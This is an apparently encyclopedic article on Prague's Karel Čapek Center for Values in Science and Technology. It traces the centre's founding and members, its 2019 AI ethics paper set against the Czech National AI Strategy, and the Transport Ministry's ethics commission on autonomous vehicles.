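# The Karel Čapek Center in Czech AI strategy and regulation

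## The centre and the making of Czech AI policy

The Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST) is a research centre in Prague that studies the ethics and law of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Three institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences set it up in 2018 with the Faculty of Science of Charles University. Its members write about robots, self-driving cars and machine minds, and at least one of them sits on national ethics committees. It is often hard to tell whether a piece of policy work belongs to the centre, one of its members or one of its founding institutes.

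### Founding and members

The centre dates from 12 October 2018, when the directors of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, Institute of State and Law and Institute of Computer Science signed a contract with a dean from Charles University, according to the Institute of State and Law's *News Archive*. The English notice in the archive mistakenly places the dean at a "Faculty of Cell Biology". Akademie věd ČR's *Akademický bulletin* (2018), the Academy's magazine, gives the correct name, the Faculty of Science. Eva Zažímalová, then the Academy's president, presented the new platform in person.

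The contract was a cooperation agreement, the term the centre itself used some months later in its ethics paper, *Etická pravidla regulace AI* (Ethical Rules for the Regulation of AI). So the centre links four existing bodies, and most of its members have their main post elsewhere.

The Karel Čapek Center is named after the Czech writer whose 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Čapek was sceptical about technology. On the centre's *About* page, the members say they share his themes of thinking machines, automation, medicine and biology, but not his attitude. In a press release three months after its founding, the centre put the ethical and legal questions of AI first, with self-driving vehicles, military systems and genetic modification as examples (Centrum Karla Čapka, 2019). Two years after the founding, autonomous vehicles headed its research programme. Members were asking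 which ethical principles should govern such cars, how the cars affect human autonomy, how safe other road users are and who will have access to the cars.

The Karel Čapek Center's people page, *Internal Members*, lists sixteen internal and twenty-six external members. The biographies are undated and some are clearly old. One still gives as current a professor's visiting chair in China that ended in 2020. The list is therefore a better guide to who has belonged to the centre than to who is active in it now.

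The philosopher David Černý is an internal member of the Karel Čapek Center. He studied in Bologna and Rome, took his doctorate at Charles University, and holds research posts at two of the founding institutes, the Institute of State and Law and the Institute of Computer Science. Tomáš Hříbek, a senior researcher at the Institute of Philosophy, works on the philosophy of mind and the ethics of new technologies. Two more internal members, Daniel Novotný and Robin Kopecký, have interests close to transport policy. Novotný is a philosopher at the University of South Bohemia, and Kopecký, an evolutionary biologist by training, studies the ethics of autonomous vehicles and people's moral intuitions. The lawyers include Linda Kolaříková, a practising attorney who publishes on AI and data, and Adam Doležal, who works on medical law at the Institute of State and Law. The computer scientists include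 Jiří Wiedermann, who directed the Institute of Computer Science from 2000 to 2012.

Being "internal" does not strictly depend on working at a founding institute. Novotný counts as internal although his university is not a founder, while Tomáš Doležal counts as external although he heads the civil law department at the Institute of State and Law, which is one of the founders.

Most of the external members are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists at foreign universities. One of them, Mária Bieliková, professor of software and information systems at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, had a direct part in EU policy as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission set up the group in 2018, and it wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, belonged to another Commission expert group, on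 liability and new technologies. Nothing in Bieliková's entry suggests that she represented the centre in Brussels or that the centre helped choose her.

### Reputation and public activity

The centre had good press within a year. In September 2019, Pohl and Růžičková (2019) told the Academy's readers in *CEVAST is a new hope for technology ethics, says Forbes magazine* that Forbes had praised the centre for "immediately convening important meetings in artificial intelligence and robot ethics". The Forbes piece was an interview with Černý and Hříbek, whom Pohl and Růžičková call the centre's co-founders. They do not name the interviewer, who was Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, according to the centre's website. Lin is an external member of the centre and was already one when he wrote the piece, since the centre names him as a member in its ethics paper,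 which describes a June 2019 conference as upcoming. The praise therefore came from a colleague and is weak evidence of how outsiders saw the centre.

Since then, the centre's public output has been mostly scholarship and events. According to its *Events* listing, it held an online symposium with a Tokyo science museum in November 2021, a lecture by Lin in November 2023 and a conference in March 2024 on a book whose thesis is that machines will never rule the world. The centre lists first on its *Research* page *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, which Černý and Hříbek edited with the external member Ryan Jenkins and Oxford University Press published in September 2022. The latest item on the centre's *News* page is the May 2025 launch of a book on large language models.

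In September 2025 the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the first Karel Čapek Lecture in Technology Ethics. The Karel Čapek Center was not the main organiser. In its announcement, *The AI Mirror* (2025), it credits a "sister institution", the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics – Prague (CETE-P), with launching the series in co-ordination with it. CETE-P is based at the Institute of Philosophy and has EU funding, and Hříbek belongs to both centres. In its report, CETE-P (2025) calls the series its annual flagship event and thanks the Karel Čapek Center for support. In June 2026 the lecture and the book launch were still the newest items on the Karel Čapek Center's front page.

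None of this is advice to a government. That is only weak evidence that the centre has stopped advising governments, because events pages seldom list committee work.

### Who makes Czech AI policy

The government and its ministries decide Czech AI policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Trade has the largest role. It was the lead author of the 2019 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and took charge of coordinating it. It also wrote the successor, the 2030 strategy, according to CzechTrade's *Czechia as a technological leader in AI* (2024). ÚNMZ, the national standards office, reports that the ministry coordinates Czech work on the EU's AI Act. There is now also a government commissioner for AI, Lukáš Kačena. In *AI jako priorita vlády* (2026), he lists strategy, legislation, regulation and coordination across the government among his tasks.

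In 2019, the Office of the Government, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, took the lead on law and ethics and on international cooperation. Other ministries remain responsible for their own fields. The Ministry of Transport, for example, already ran a working group on autonomous driving, and one short-term goal in 2019 was to add the ethics of automated vehicles to the group's agenda.

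Academic bodies have an advisory role in this system, as the government's 2019 strategy shows most clearly. *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (Vláda České republiky, 2019) provides for a twenty-seat AI Committee to oversee the plan. Most seats went to ministers' deputies, state agencies, employers and trade unions. The president of the Academy, the director of the Institute of State and Law and a representative of the universities had one seat each, and the centre had none. A smaller executive committee was to do the ongoing work, and its four seats were all for people from the government: the minister of industry and trade, his deputy for digitalisation, the state secretary for European affairs and a ministry commissioner for European AI centres.

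The Institute of State and Law also co-led the chapter on law and ethics with the Office of the Government. The strategy did not change the legal division of responsibilities among the ministries, so the institute could draft, convene and recommend, but a minister or the cabinet still had to make the decisions.

In November 2026, the cabinet created a Government Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system. The prime minister chairs it, with the minister of industry and trade as first deputy and the AI commissioner as executive deputy, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026). The council will coordinate the national strategy and prepare major decisions for the cabinet, and the Ministry of Industry and Trade will run it. Its members also include researchers and company founders. Brejlová, in *Česko má Radu pro umělou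 inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, names six of them, none of whom is on the centre's list of members, but she lists only part of the council. The older AI Committee continues to meet. It discussed the new council on 1 December, according to the ministry's social media account, Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026).

On the day it created the council, the cabinet also approved a bill naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Parliament has not yet passed the bill. The Czech Telecommunication Office would be the main supervisor. According to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026), the Czech National Bank would supervise banks and insurers, and the data protection office would also have some supervisory duties. The standards office would vet the firms that certify AI systems, and the Czech Standardization Agency would run a "sandbox"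 where companies test new systems under supervision. None of these authorities is a research institute.

### The guidelines, the strategy and the AI Act

Any account of the centre's policy role has to refer to three texts, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

The High-Level Expert Group wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and published its draft on 18 December 2018, two months after the centre's founding. Centrum Karla Čapka describes AI as trustworthy when it respects fundamental rights, values and ethical principles and is technically robust and reliable. The guidelines are non-binding advice to developers and governments.

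The 2019 strategy was the Czech government's plan for AI until the 2030 strategy replaced it in 2024. The cabinet approved it on 6 May 2019, according to the Ministry of Industry and Trade (Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu). Its seven chapters range from research to international cooperation, and each has a lead body and goals for 2021, 2027 and 2035.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state. It sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and bans some uses. Dolejš (2026), in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze*, reports that it became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, with transparency duties first and stricter rules later. The European Parliament had approved a postponement of some parts, and Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, credits much of the postponement to Czech negotiators.

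A Czech research centre could hope to influence the 2019 strategy directly by sending a paper to its drafters in Prague. Ministers and members of the European Parliament settled the wording of the AI Act, so a group of Prague philosophers and lawyers would have had to work mainly through the Czech government's position, or later through the Czech law that puts the act into effect.

### What counts as the centre's own act

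The ethics paper is the simplest case of involvement, because its title page lists the centre as the only author. Whoever wrote the text, the centre presented it as its own view and is responsible for its content.

A member's personal appointment does not necessarily represent the centre. Novotný writes in his academic profile that he serves on several national ethics committees, for bioethics, transportation and AI. He lists his university post first, then calls himself an associate of the centre and of two research centres abroad. He may bring ideas he developed with colleagues in Prague to those committees, but a committee member gives his own judgement and is free to argue for something that others at the centre reject. Saying that he represents the centre would require some evidence that it nominated him or that he reports back to it.

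The state also gives tasks to the Institute of State and Law, one of the four founders of the Karel Čapek Center. One of these is the AI Observatory and Forum, a platform of experts on legal and ethical rules for AI. According to the AI Observatory and Forum, the institute coordinates it jointly with the Office of the Government, and within the institute it belongs to a separate project, the Center for Innovations and Cyberlaw Research. The institute's role as a founder of the Karel Čapek Center does not make the Observatory the centre's work.

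Counting only signed documents will miss some of the centre's influence, perhaps most of it, because nearly all its members have their posts elsewhere and naturally act through their own institutes. Černý, for example, has posts at two founding institutes, so it can be hard to separate the centre's work from theirs. But a looser rule would have no clear limit, because the three institutes employ many researchers who have nothing to do with the centre. A member's appointment or an institute's task can still count as the centre's influence if a ministry, the member or the centre itself links it to the centre. Otherwise, the credit belongs to the person or institute that did the work.

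## The centre's ethics paper and the 2019 National AI Strategy

In its eighteen-page ethics paper, written in Czech, the centre sets out which ethical rules AI should follow and asks for a role in writing them for the Czech state.

### Date and purpose

Centrum Karla Čapka probably wrote the undated paper in the first three months of 2019. The paper cites the EU's draft guidelines of 18 December 2018 and refers to a June 2019 conference as still to come. It does not mention the final guidelines, which came out on 8 April 2019, according to Zaza (2020) in *AI policy in the Czech Republic*. It also cites only an outline of the national strategy, although a full draft existed by 18 March.

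The centre quotes the outline's aim of making Czechia a "country of robots". The same phrase later headed Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's foreword to the final strategy, so the centre had evidently seen a real planning document. The centre does not explain how it got the outline. Nothing in the paper, or in the draft or final strategy, shows that a ministry commissioned or received the paper.

### Results or principles

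The centre first complains that Czechia lags well behind the rest of the EU and the United States. It knew of only one Czech doctoral programme in applied ethics, which dealt almost entirely with medicine, and of no Czech guidelines for AI, even in draft. It warns that without trustworthy AI the public may panic and reject the technology, and it wants ethics to guide AI from the first research onwards. It then considers two families of ethical theory that could supply the rules.

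In consequentialist ethics, only the results of an action determine whether it is right. In the centre's formal version, an AI system can choose among actions A1 to An, and the right and obligatory action is the one whose consequences bring the most utility. The centre sees a practical advantage in applying this approach to machines, because people can judge the results of a machine's actions without first settling whether a machine can be morally responsible.

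Under this method, a self-driving car facing a possible collision lists its options, such as swerving left, swerving right, braking hard or carrying on. It predicts the consequences of each option, adds up the expected harm to everyone involved and takes the option with the lowest total. This requires a common scale for property damage, injury and death. For example, braking might break a pedestrian's leg, while swerving would certainly wreck an empty parked car. The self-driving car can compare the two only if someone has already decided how much property damage equals a given risk of a broken leg.

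The centre also uses the example of a medical robot to show why a single rule is attractive. The robot has three rules: minimise the patient's suffering, respect the patient's autonomous wishes, and do not kill. If a patient whose pain nothing can relieve repeatedly asks to die, respecting the patient's wishes conflicts with the ban on killing, and the robot has no way to choose between them. A consequentialist robot would not have this problem, because it would have only one rule.

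The centre still rejects consequentialism as a general basis for regulating AI. People disagree about whether the utility to be maximised is happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Even if they agreed, a machine could not calculate exactly how much happiness an action would add.

In one variant of the theory, society chooses the general norms that would have the best results if people internalised them, and judges individual actions by those norms. This partly avoids the problem of measurement, because the people who choose the norms would do the measuring and the machine would only have to follow them. The centre describes this variant but gives no separate response to it.

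Deontological ethics derives duties and prohibitions from general principles, as the professional codes of doctors, judges and journalists already do. The centre's example is a medical robot that could save five dying patients by taking the organs of one healthy person. The robot classes this as murder, which its norms forbid in all circumstances, so it refuses regardless of how many lives it could save. The centre prefers this approach mainly because it fits better with human rights conventions and with respect for dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. That doesn't make the theory true, but it is a good reason for a regulator to prefer it, since a rule that let a machine kill one person to save five would be very hard to reconcile with the right to life.

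### The five principles and their conflicts

The centre adopts the five principles that, by its account, come up most often in AI ethics:

- **Beneficence.** AI should actively improve people's welfare. This can include supporting democracy and the rule of law.
- **Non-maleficence.** AI should not harm people, physically or psychologically. The centre thinks this principle can also justify norms against harming the environment and animals.
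- **Autonomy.** AI should not deceive people, limit their informed choices or unjustifiably restrict their freedom of belief, speech and movement.
- **Fairness.** AI should not discriminate. Where it is scarce, everyone's needs deserve fair consideration, though not everyone will get an equal share. A hospital with one surgical robot cannot use it for every patient, but it must consider everyone who is waiting for that kind of operation.
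- **Transparency.** People should be able to check AI systems and understand them at least in outline.

Other writers add principles such as safety, responsibility and privacy. The centre regards these as more specific forms of its five.

The centre used the example of a medical robot and a suffering patient to show what can go wrong when a machine has several norms, but then recommended five principles that would each produce many norms. In that case, autonomy favours granting the patient's wish, and non-maleficence seems to forbid it. The centre neither ranks the principles nor gives a procedure for weighing them.

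The centre does not say whether killing someone at their own request is murder, which is a main point of disagreement in debates on euthanasia. Its organ example, in which the ban on murder has no exceptions, therefore does not establish whether the ban ranks above autonomy. If the ban also covered the suffering patient, the robot would have to refuse, and the ban would override autonomy whenever the two conflicted.

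Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty. The centre reserves consequentialism for narrow uses in which a machine has few options and minimising harm can stand in for maximising utility, and it thinks cars are very likely one of them. For collisions, it expects a solution that combines the five principles with a calculation of harm. It does not say which should take priority when the least harmful manoeuvre would kill a bystander who was otherwise safe. Considering only harm makes measurement easier, but the car still needs a common scale for property damage, injury and death.

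The centre calls the principles a first step and expects a long search for ways to apply them, especially where AI must distribute harm or scarce resources. It thinks this will require research into people's moral intuitions as well as abstract argument. The paper was a reasonable start for a public discussion, but it did not give engineers enough guidance to program a self-driving car.

### What the centre asked for

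The centre's most immediate request was for a group of ethics experts inside a ministry, most likely the Ministry of Industry and Trade. It suggested that the government put the centre in charge of assembling the group. It also wanted the EU draft to start a professional and public debate leading to Czech guidelines for the research, development and use of AI, which would be binding in the long term. The centre proposed a website, possibly its own, to teach the public about the benefits and safety of AI.

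In the medium term, the centre wanted doctoral programmes in AI ethics and named the three Academy institutes that had founded it as possible hosts. Graduates could then help the government apply its guidelines and check that others followed them. Companies and research organisations would get specialised certificate courses backed by scientific institutions and the Ministry of Industry and Trade.

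The long-term proposals included laws on safety and liability, technical standards, thorough testing, and ethics committees at national and company level. AI systems would also log each decision and how they reached it, so that people could find mistakes and adjust the system to avoid repeating them.

Several of these proposals would have given work to the centre or its founding institutes, so the paper was partly a bid for a role in government. It was natural for the centre to offer its own specialists, though, since by its account the country had very few.

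### The drafting of the strategy

The government produced its strategy in about three months. Ministry staff and one outside expert formed the writing team, but academics wrote most of the material on law and ethics, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Being AIware* (2020), which does not name the academics. The first draft went to all the ministries and to outside bodies, including researchers in law and ethics, and the drafters worked the comments into the final version. The centre could therefore have contributed during the writing or the consultation.

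Chapter 6 of the strategy covers ethics, law, consumer protection and security. The table below compares the centre's main proposals with the Czech government's (Vláda České republiky) draft of 18 March 2019 and its final text of May 2019. The entries come from chapter 6 unless another chapter is given.

| The centre's proposal | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics group in a ministry, assembled by the centre | Expert platform organised with the Institute of State and Law | Same plan, now a "platform and forum" |
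| Binding national guidelines | Codes of ethics for individual industries by 2027 | Same codes, plus a public consultation that covers the EU guidelines |
| Doctoral programmes in AI ethics | Doctoral programme on the social, economic and legal effects of AI (chapter 1) | Same programme with security added (chapter 4), plus support for interdisciplinary study fields |
| Courses with a certificate | Specialised courses and a certified method for implementation | Unchanged |
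| National and company ethics committees | None | None |
| Logs of AI decisions | None, though it plans a certified method for auditing systems | Unchanged |
| Public education | Education about the regulation and ethics of AI | Unchanged |

The expert platform comes closest to the ethics group the centre wanted, but it differs in most respects. The government gave the work to the Institute of State and Law, which is only one of the centre's founding institutes. It modelled the platform on the European Commission's "Observatory and Forum" bodies and planned to include companies and non-governmental organisations as well as academics. The platform's task was to monitor legal and ethical rules, whereas the centre had wanted a group of ethics specialists inside a ministry.

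The institute was co-lead of chapter 6 in both the March draft and the May version, while the lead changed from the Ministry of Justice to the Office of the Government. The institute's director had a seat on the AI Committee because the strategy reserved places for the bodies that led or co-led its chapters. The director already had this seat in the March draft, when the committee was to have only thirteen members.

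The centre favoured binding national guidelines, which would set common rules for everyone. The government instead chose codes for individual industries, which can suit the needs of each one. It noted in both versions that Czech law on AI depends heavily on the EU and other international bodies. Separate binding Czech rules might soon have clashed with European ones.

The government also changed its plans for vehicles. In March it proposed a new expert group from several ministries to prepare legislation on autonomous vehicles. In the final text it dropped that group and gave the ethics of automated vehicles to the Ministry of Transport's existing working group. This subject was the closest to the centre's research, but the ethics paper did not recommend either arrangement.

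### Whether the paper influenced the strategy

The final strategy does not name the centre. "Karel Čapek" appears only in the foreword, where Babiš is referring to the writer. The acknowledgements name three AI platforms but thank the Academy's experts only as a group, in the same words as the March draft. Members of the centre may have been among those experts, but the group could have included many others, since the Academy had 97 people in AI research according to the strategy's appendix.

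Similar proposals in the centre's paper and the strategy are poor evidence of influence, because the strategy's drafters had another source for most of them. On 10 December 2018, before the centre finished its paper, a team of lawyers completed a study for the Office of the Government, *Analýza právně-etických aspektů rozvoje umělé inteligence a jejích aplikací v ČR* (Krausová, Matejka and colleagues, 2018). The lawyers recommended codes of ethics for individual industries, specialised ethics teaching, ethics committees in research, and a specialised centre to keep assessing the social effects of AI.

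The study was part of a larger project on the potential of AI in Czechia, which the government acknowledges as the basis of its strategy. The project's summary report, *Výzkum potenciálu rozvoje umělé inteligence v České republice* (Faťun, Kučera and colleagues, 2018), lists the legal team under the Institute of State and Law, not the centre. The study's influence is also easier to see in chapter 6 than the ethics paper's. Krausová and colleagues recommended regulatory sandboxes and data trusts, neither of which the ethics paper mentions, and the government planned work on both. Data trusts are pools of data that developers can use without legal restrictions.

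The centre and the drafters also drew on the same European material. Krausová and colleagues quote a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament called for an ethical framework based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. These correspond to four of the centre's five principles, and the Parliament mentions transparency in the same passage. Two groups working from the same EU documents could easily have made similar proposals independently.

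The order of events does not support the centre's case either, because the platform, the industry codes, the specialised courses and the doctoral programme were all in the March draft, and the ethics paper could have come before or after that draft.

Changes between March and May are more promising as evidence of the centre's influence, because researchers in law and ethics commented on the draft in that period. Some would have pleased the centre. Besides the interdisciplinary study fields, the government added a plan to let research institutions outside the universities run their own doctoral programmes in AI. This is close to the centre's idea of basing programmes at Academy institutes, although it would have benefited the whole Academy, and any of its institutes could have asked for it. The new references to the EU guidelines were probably added because the final guidelines came out between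 the two versions. No document links any of the changes to the centre.

There is also some evidence against a strong influence. The strategy has no list of ethical principles, although the five principles would have been the easiest part of the ethics paper to copy.

### Outside assessments

Zaza, an analyst with the Czech Institute for Politics and Society, compared the strategy with the EU guidelines. The final guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Zaza thought the strategy's drafters took these principles into account but did not state them or connect the strategy to the guidelines' seven practical requirements for trustworthy AI. Zaza saw competitiveness, research and commercially viable innovation as the strategy's main concerns. One recommendation for later versions was to record AI systems' decisions and the process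 behind them, much as the centre had proposed.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law looked at who had taken part in the drafting. It praised the government for consulting many officials, academics and business representatives in a short time, but found that human rights organisations had played no role. Only one civil society organisation attended the public workshop. People interviewed for the assessment said that few rights groups had felt able to contribute, because they lacked knowledge of AI and did not yet see it as urgent.

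The strategy also has no chapter on human rights. Its drafters replied that respect for rights was part of every new policy. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law still asked the government to involve rights groups and marginalised people in the next revision and to set criteria for assessing how AI systems affect human rights.

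## Advice to the Ministry of Transport on autonomous vehicles, from 2020

The 2019 strategy left the ethics of automated vehicles to the Ministry of Transport's existing working group. A year later, the ministry set up a separate ethics commission and chose David Černý, an internal member of the Karel Čapek Center, as chairman. He still held the post at the end of 2025.

### The commission and its members

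The ministry announced the commission on 21 April 2020 in *The operation of automated and autonomous vehicles will be dealt with by…* (Ministry of Transport, 2020), though the commission dates its founding to March. Černý had twelve colleagues on the commission. The ministry asked them to study how people and machines interact, how AI behaves in accidents, how available and secure shared data are, and who is responsible for software and infrastructure. The commission, which can only advise, was to recommend by the end of 2020 how to bring autonomous vehicles smoothly into normal traffic.

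A ministry grant to the Transport Research Centre, a public research institution, paid for the project, according to the Ministry of Transport Ethics Committee's *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021). Petr Zámečník of the centre led the project and was the commission's vice-chairman.

At least six of the commission's original thirteen members appear on the Karel Čapek Center's undated membership lists. Černý, Tomáš Hříbek, Daniel Novotný, Jiří Wiedermann and Adam Doležal are listed as internal members, and Tomáš Doležal as an external member. Linda Kolaříková, another internal member, helped with the 2021 report as an invited expert and later joined the commission. The other original seats went to people from Škoda Auto, the testing company TÜV SÜD Czech, a law firm, research institutes and two technical universities.

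The ministry's announcement lists Černý under the Institute of Philosophy, while the 2021 report lists him under the Institute of State and Law and the Institute of Computer Science. Both documents give every member's employer, but neither mentions the Karel Čapek Center. Although people from the centre held almost half the seats, nothing in either document suggests that the ministry had asked the centre itself for advice.

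### The recommendations of May 2021

The commission finished its report, *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (Etická komise Ministerstva dopravy, 2021), about five months late. The report makes six ethical, six legal and nine technical recommendations.

They rest on seven principles: non-maleficence, beneficence, dignity, autonomy, justice, inclusiveness and responsibility. Four of these are also in the centre's ethics paper, but they are standard in applied ethics, and the commission cites medical ethics and a 2020 European Commission document as precedents. The commission's bibliography omits the ethics paper but lists the book on vehicle ethics that Černý and Hříbek were then editing.

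The commission gives its ethical recommendations equal weight. If two of them conflict, someone has to analyse the case and decide which matters more. The commission says this needs a method but does not supply one.

The third ethical recommendation is to protect public health, which includes road safety. The commission treats the promised safety gains as unproven. It estimates that accident researchers study only about 0.00004% of the distance people travel, so it is unclear how often human drivers prevent crashes in the rest. It wants a cost-benefit analysis at every major technical change, comparing accidents, noise, emissions, jobs and stress hormones before and after. It also wants an independent body to collect the basic data, because manufacturers have an interest in the result.

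The first legal recommendation is for the law to keep up with the technology and protect life and health as much as possible. The commission would accept automated vehicles only if they caused less total harm than human drivers, and it says economic gains cannot justify more dangerous roads.

In its fourth legal recommendation, the commission calls for clear and fair rules on liability. It thinks Czech law already has a suitable basis in strict liability, under which the operator of a vehicle pays for harm caused by its operation even without being at fault. An injured person has to show that the special nature of the vehicle's operation led to a damaging event, that harm occurred and that the event caused the harm. The victim can get compensation without anyone having to work out why an algorithm made a particular choice. The rules on recovering the money afterwards, for example when an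 information system failed, may need changes.

The fifth legal recommendation is to assess whether compulsory insurance needs adapting. The sixth covers criminal law, which the commission considers adequate for now, although attacks on traffic systems might later need a separate offence. The sixth ethical recommendation is to build a "culture of responsibility", with certified ethics courses for managers and development teams. The commission argues that enforcing duties from outside takes almost constant supervision and can make people resentful.

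**Personal data.** The fourth ethical recommendation is to handle data transparently, fairly and securely. The third legal recommendation adds that companies should collect as little personal data as possible, and only with consent. Passengers should be able to refuse to share data for advertising without losing any of the car's functions. The law should also limit how long companies keep the data, for example to six months, and bar general transfers to the authorities, with a possible exception for criminal proceedings.

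In the ethical part, the commission asks whether a car should have a basic mode that needs no explicit consent, for passengers who reject the basic conditions, but it leaves the question open. A strict consent rule would also be hard to apply to pedestrians whom a car's sensors record in passing.

The same recommendation also covers fairness, because learning systems can pick up hidden preferences. A car that looks for "safe" routes might avoid districts with a bad reputation and deepen their isolation. The commission wants such preferences to be under public control and asks for algorithms that people can at least partly interpret.

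The fifth ethical recommendation is to require a positive environmental impact. The commission doubts that this will happen by itself, since cheap shared cars could draw passengers away from public transport. It expects a benefit only if cleaner energy replaces fossil fuels at the same time. It says manufacturers should publish verified figures for emissions, energy use and data use, disclose the origin of certain metals, and recycle as much of each vehicle as possible.

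The commission's most striking environmental concern is data processing. It estimates that a worldwide fleet of shared, fully automated cars would produce 3.5 to 15.9 times as much data as internet traffic. EU transport uses about 2.5 times as much energy as the internet, so processing the cars' data would take about 1.4 to 6.4 times as much energy as all EU transport, which the commission rounds to 1.5 to 7 times. This calculation assumes that a unit of car data needs as much energy as a unit of internet data, and it compares a worldwide fleet with transport in the EU alone. The estimate is too rough to use as a forecast, but it is a reason to measure energy use.

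The first ethical recommendation is to plan automated vehicles as part of a "vision of big mobility", which also covers cities, health and nature. Otherwise, the commission warns, lobbyists might one day seek a ban on cycling because cyclists are hard for algorithms to predict. The commission would start with farming and freight, where the benefits are greatest and the disruption smallest. The second ethical recommendation is to monitor ethical effects and public attitudes, because support for the technology depends on trust. The second legal recommendation is to keep road traffic law under review. At the time, the law required drivers to give driving their full attention, which ruled out normal use of cars that need less attention.

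The nine technical recommendations are mostly about making the others workable:

| Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Review how researchers, industry and road managers work together | A small country cannot support many competing top teams |
| Make roads match their official standards | Cars depend on correct signs, markings and maps |
| Develop a method for measuring safety | The authorities need to compare automated and human-driven cars |
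| Keep vehicle software in line with current law | Rules will change during a car's life, and corrections must reach every car with the same algorithm |
| Protect people's driving skills | Assistance systems weaken drivers' judgement of speed and distance |
| Build trust in both directions between each driver and the system | Drivers who step in only when the system fails are more likely to make mistakes |
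| Set rules for road tests and bring Czech conditions into international rules | Czech roads have many level crossings, narrow stretches and missing markings |
| Align road standards, automated driving and the behaviour of other drivers | Other drivers could keep cutting in front of a cautious car |
| Write a short consumer guide | Inflated expectations could end in moral panic |

### Unavoidable collisions

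The commission sets no fixed rule for unavoidable collisions. In its third ethical recommendation, it says that such dilemmas usually have no generally accepted solution. It suggests looking for one through reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their moral theories and intuitions until the two agree.

The ministry went further in a public questionnaire about the report, *Dotazník ke zprávě Etické komise* (Ministerstvo dopravy). In one question, a car will hit two pedestrians if it turns left and one if it turns right. The ministry comments that most authors would minimise total harm and refers readers to the third ethical recommendation, which does not contain that rule.

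Suppose that all the pedestrians would suffer equally serious injuries, that the passengers are safe either way and that braking cannot help. The commission's principles then apply as follows:

1. Life and health rank above property. The car may not injure a pedestrian to save its own bodywork, but this does not help it choose between pedestrians.
2. Non-maleficence forbids deliberate harm. Both turns injure someone, so this principle does not clearly favour either.
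3. Protecting public health favours turning right, because one injury is less harm than two.
4. Everyone has a right to equal treatment in the use of automated vehicles, under the fourth ethical recommendation. The commission's explicit ban covers the distribution of services, but it also names pedestrians among the people who may need protection. Applied to collisions, the right would stop the car from choosing by age, sex or race.

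The car should turn right because this minimises harm. Equal treatment alone would not give this answer, since a coin toss would also treat the pedestrians equally by giving each the same chance of escape. Equal treatment matters more when the numbers are the same. If the choice were between an old man and a young woman, counting their remaining years of life would favour the woman, but the rule would forbid doing so.

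A car that minimises harm must sometimes sacrifice its own passengers. If it could avoid two pedestrians only by hitting a wall and killing its single passenger, it would have to hit the wall. The ministry reports that people in Czechia and abroad accept this in general but would not trust such a car with their own lives or their families'. This is a serious problem even for someone who cares only about total harm, because if buyers reject the cars and keep driving themselves, more people could die than the rule would save.

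In partial reply, the commission says that first reactions to a technology often change with experience, so lawmakers should not turn them directly into rules. But it tells manufacturers not to build cars that customers will not buy, which would count against a car that sacrifices its passengers. In the legal part, it treats such a car as a real possibility and asks how insurance would work and whom the manufacturer would have to inform. It neither approves nor forbids the design, and the ministry leaves the dilemma to researchers.

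### The questionnaire and the research project

The questionnaire has six multiple-choice questions, covering collisions, safety, liability, data, the environment and what the law already allowed. The document includes commentary but no results, and it does not mention the Karel Čapek Center.

In it, the ministry is more optimistic than the commission was. It attributes 93.5% of accidents to human factors and says autonomous vehicles could ideally prevent all of these, though it expects them to prevent fewer in practice. It does not mention the commission's point about crashes that human drivers prevent.

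An undated article in the engineering weekly Technický týdeník describes a separate research project meant to find out what people want from autonomous cars. The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic gave it 4.5 million crowns. The team came from the University of South Bohemia, the Institute of State and Law, the Institute of Philosophy and Charles University's Faculty of Science. They planned to show people model collisions in an online questionnaire, study their moral intuitions and buying preferences, and produce an ethical analysis that developers could use in control software.

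Three of the project's four institutions are founders of the centre, and Novotný spoke for the project in the article. But the article does not mention the centre, so the project belongs to the four institutions. The article came out before the project ended and contains no findings.

Staff of the Institute of State and Law and the Faculty of Science ran a survey on the same subject in 2019. According to the commission's report, it found that Czech moral intuitions did not differ fundamentally from those in other countries, and it pointed to a risk of moral panic and possible opposition to some rules for distributing harm. The commission does not say whether the survey was part of the funded project. It recommends repeating the research at least every three years, partly because attitudes may change with the technology.

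### The commission since 2021

In March 2022 the commission held a workshop on its recommendations at the Institute of State and Law. The invitation, *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (Etická komise Ministerstva dopravy, 2022), gave Černý's institute address for registration.

In 2023 the commission produced an ethical and legal analysis of data collection, liability and privacy, with recommendations for Czech legislation, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Plnění a aktualizace Plánu autonomní mobility do roku 2025*. It also produced a brochure for users of automated vehicles and a handbook for civil servants. The ministry says the commission's expertise helped it join FAME, a European project on common conditions for testing automated vehicles.

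The commission marked its fifth anniversary with a conference in Prague on 26 and 27 June 2025. The programme, *Konference Autonomní doprava v mezioborové perspektivě* (2025), includes talks by Černý on big mobility, Hříbek on cities without drivers, Robin Kopecký on moral differences between people and machines, and Adam Doležal on liability. All four are internal members of the centre, but the programme lists them under Academy institutes.

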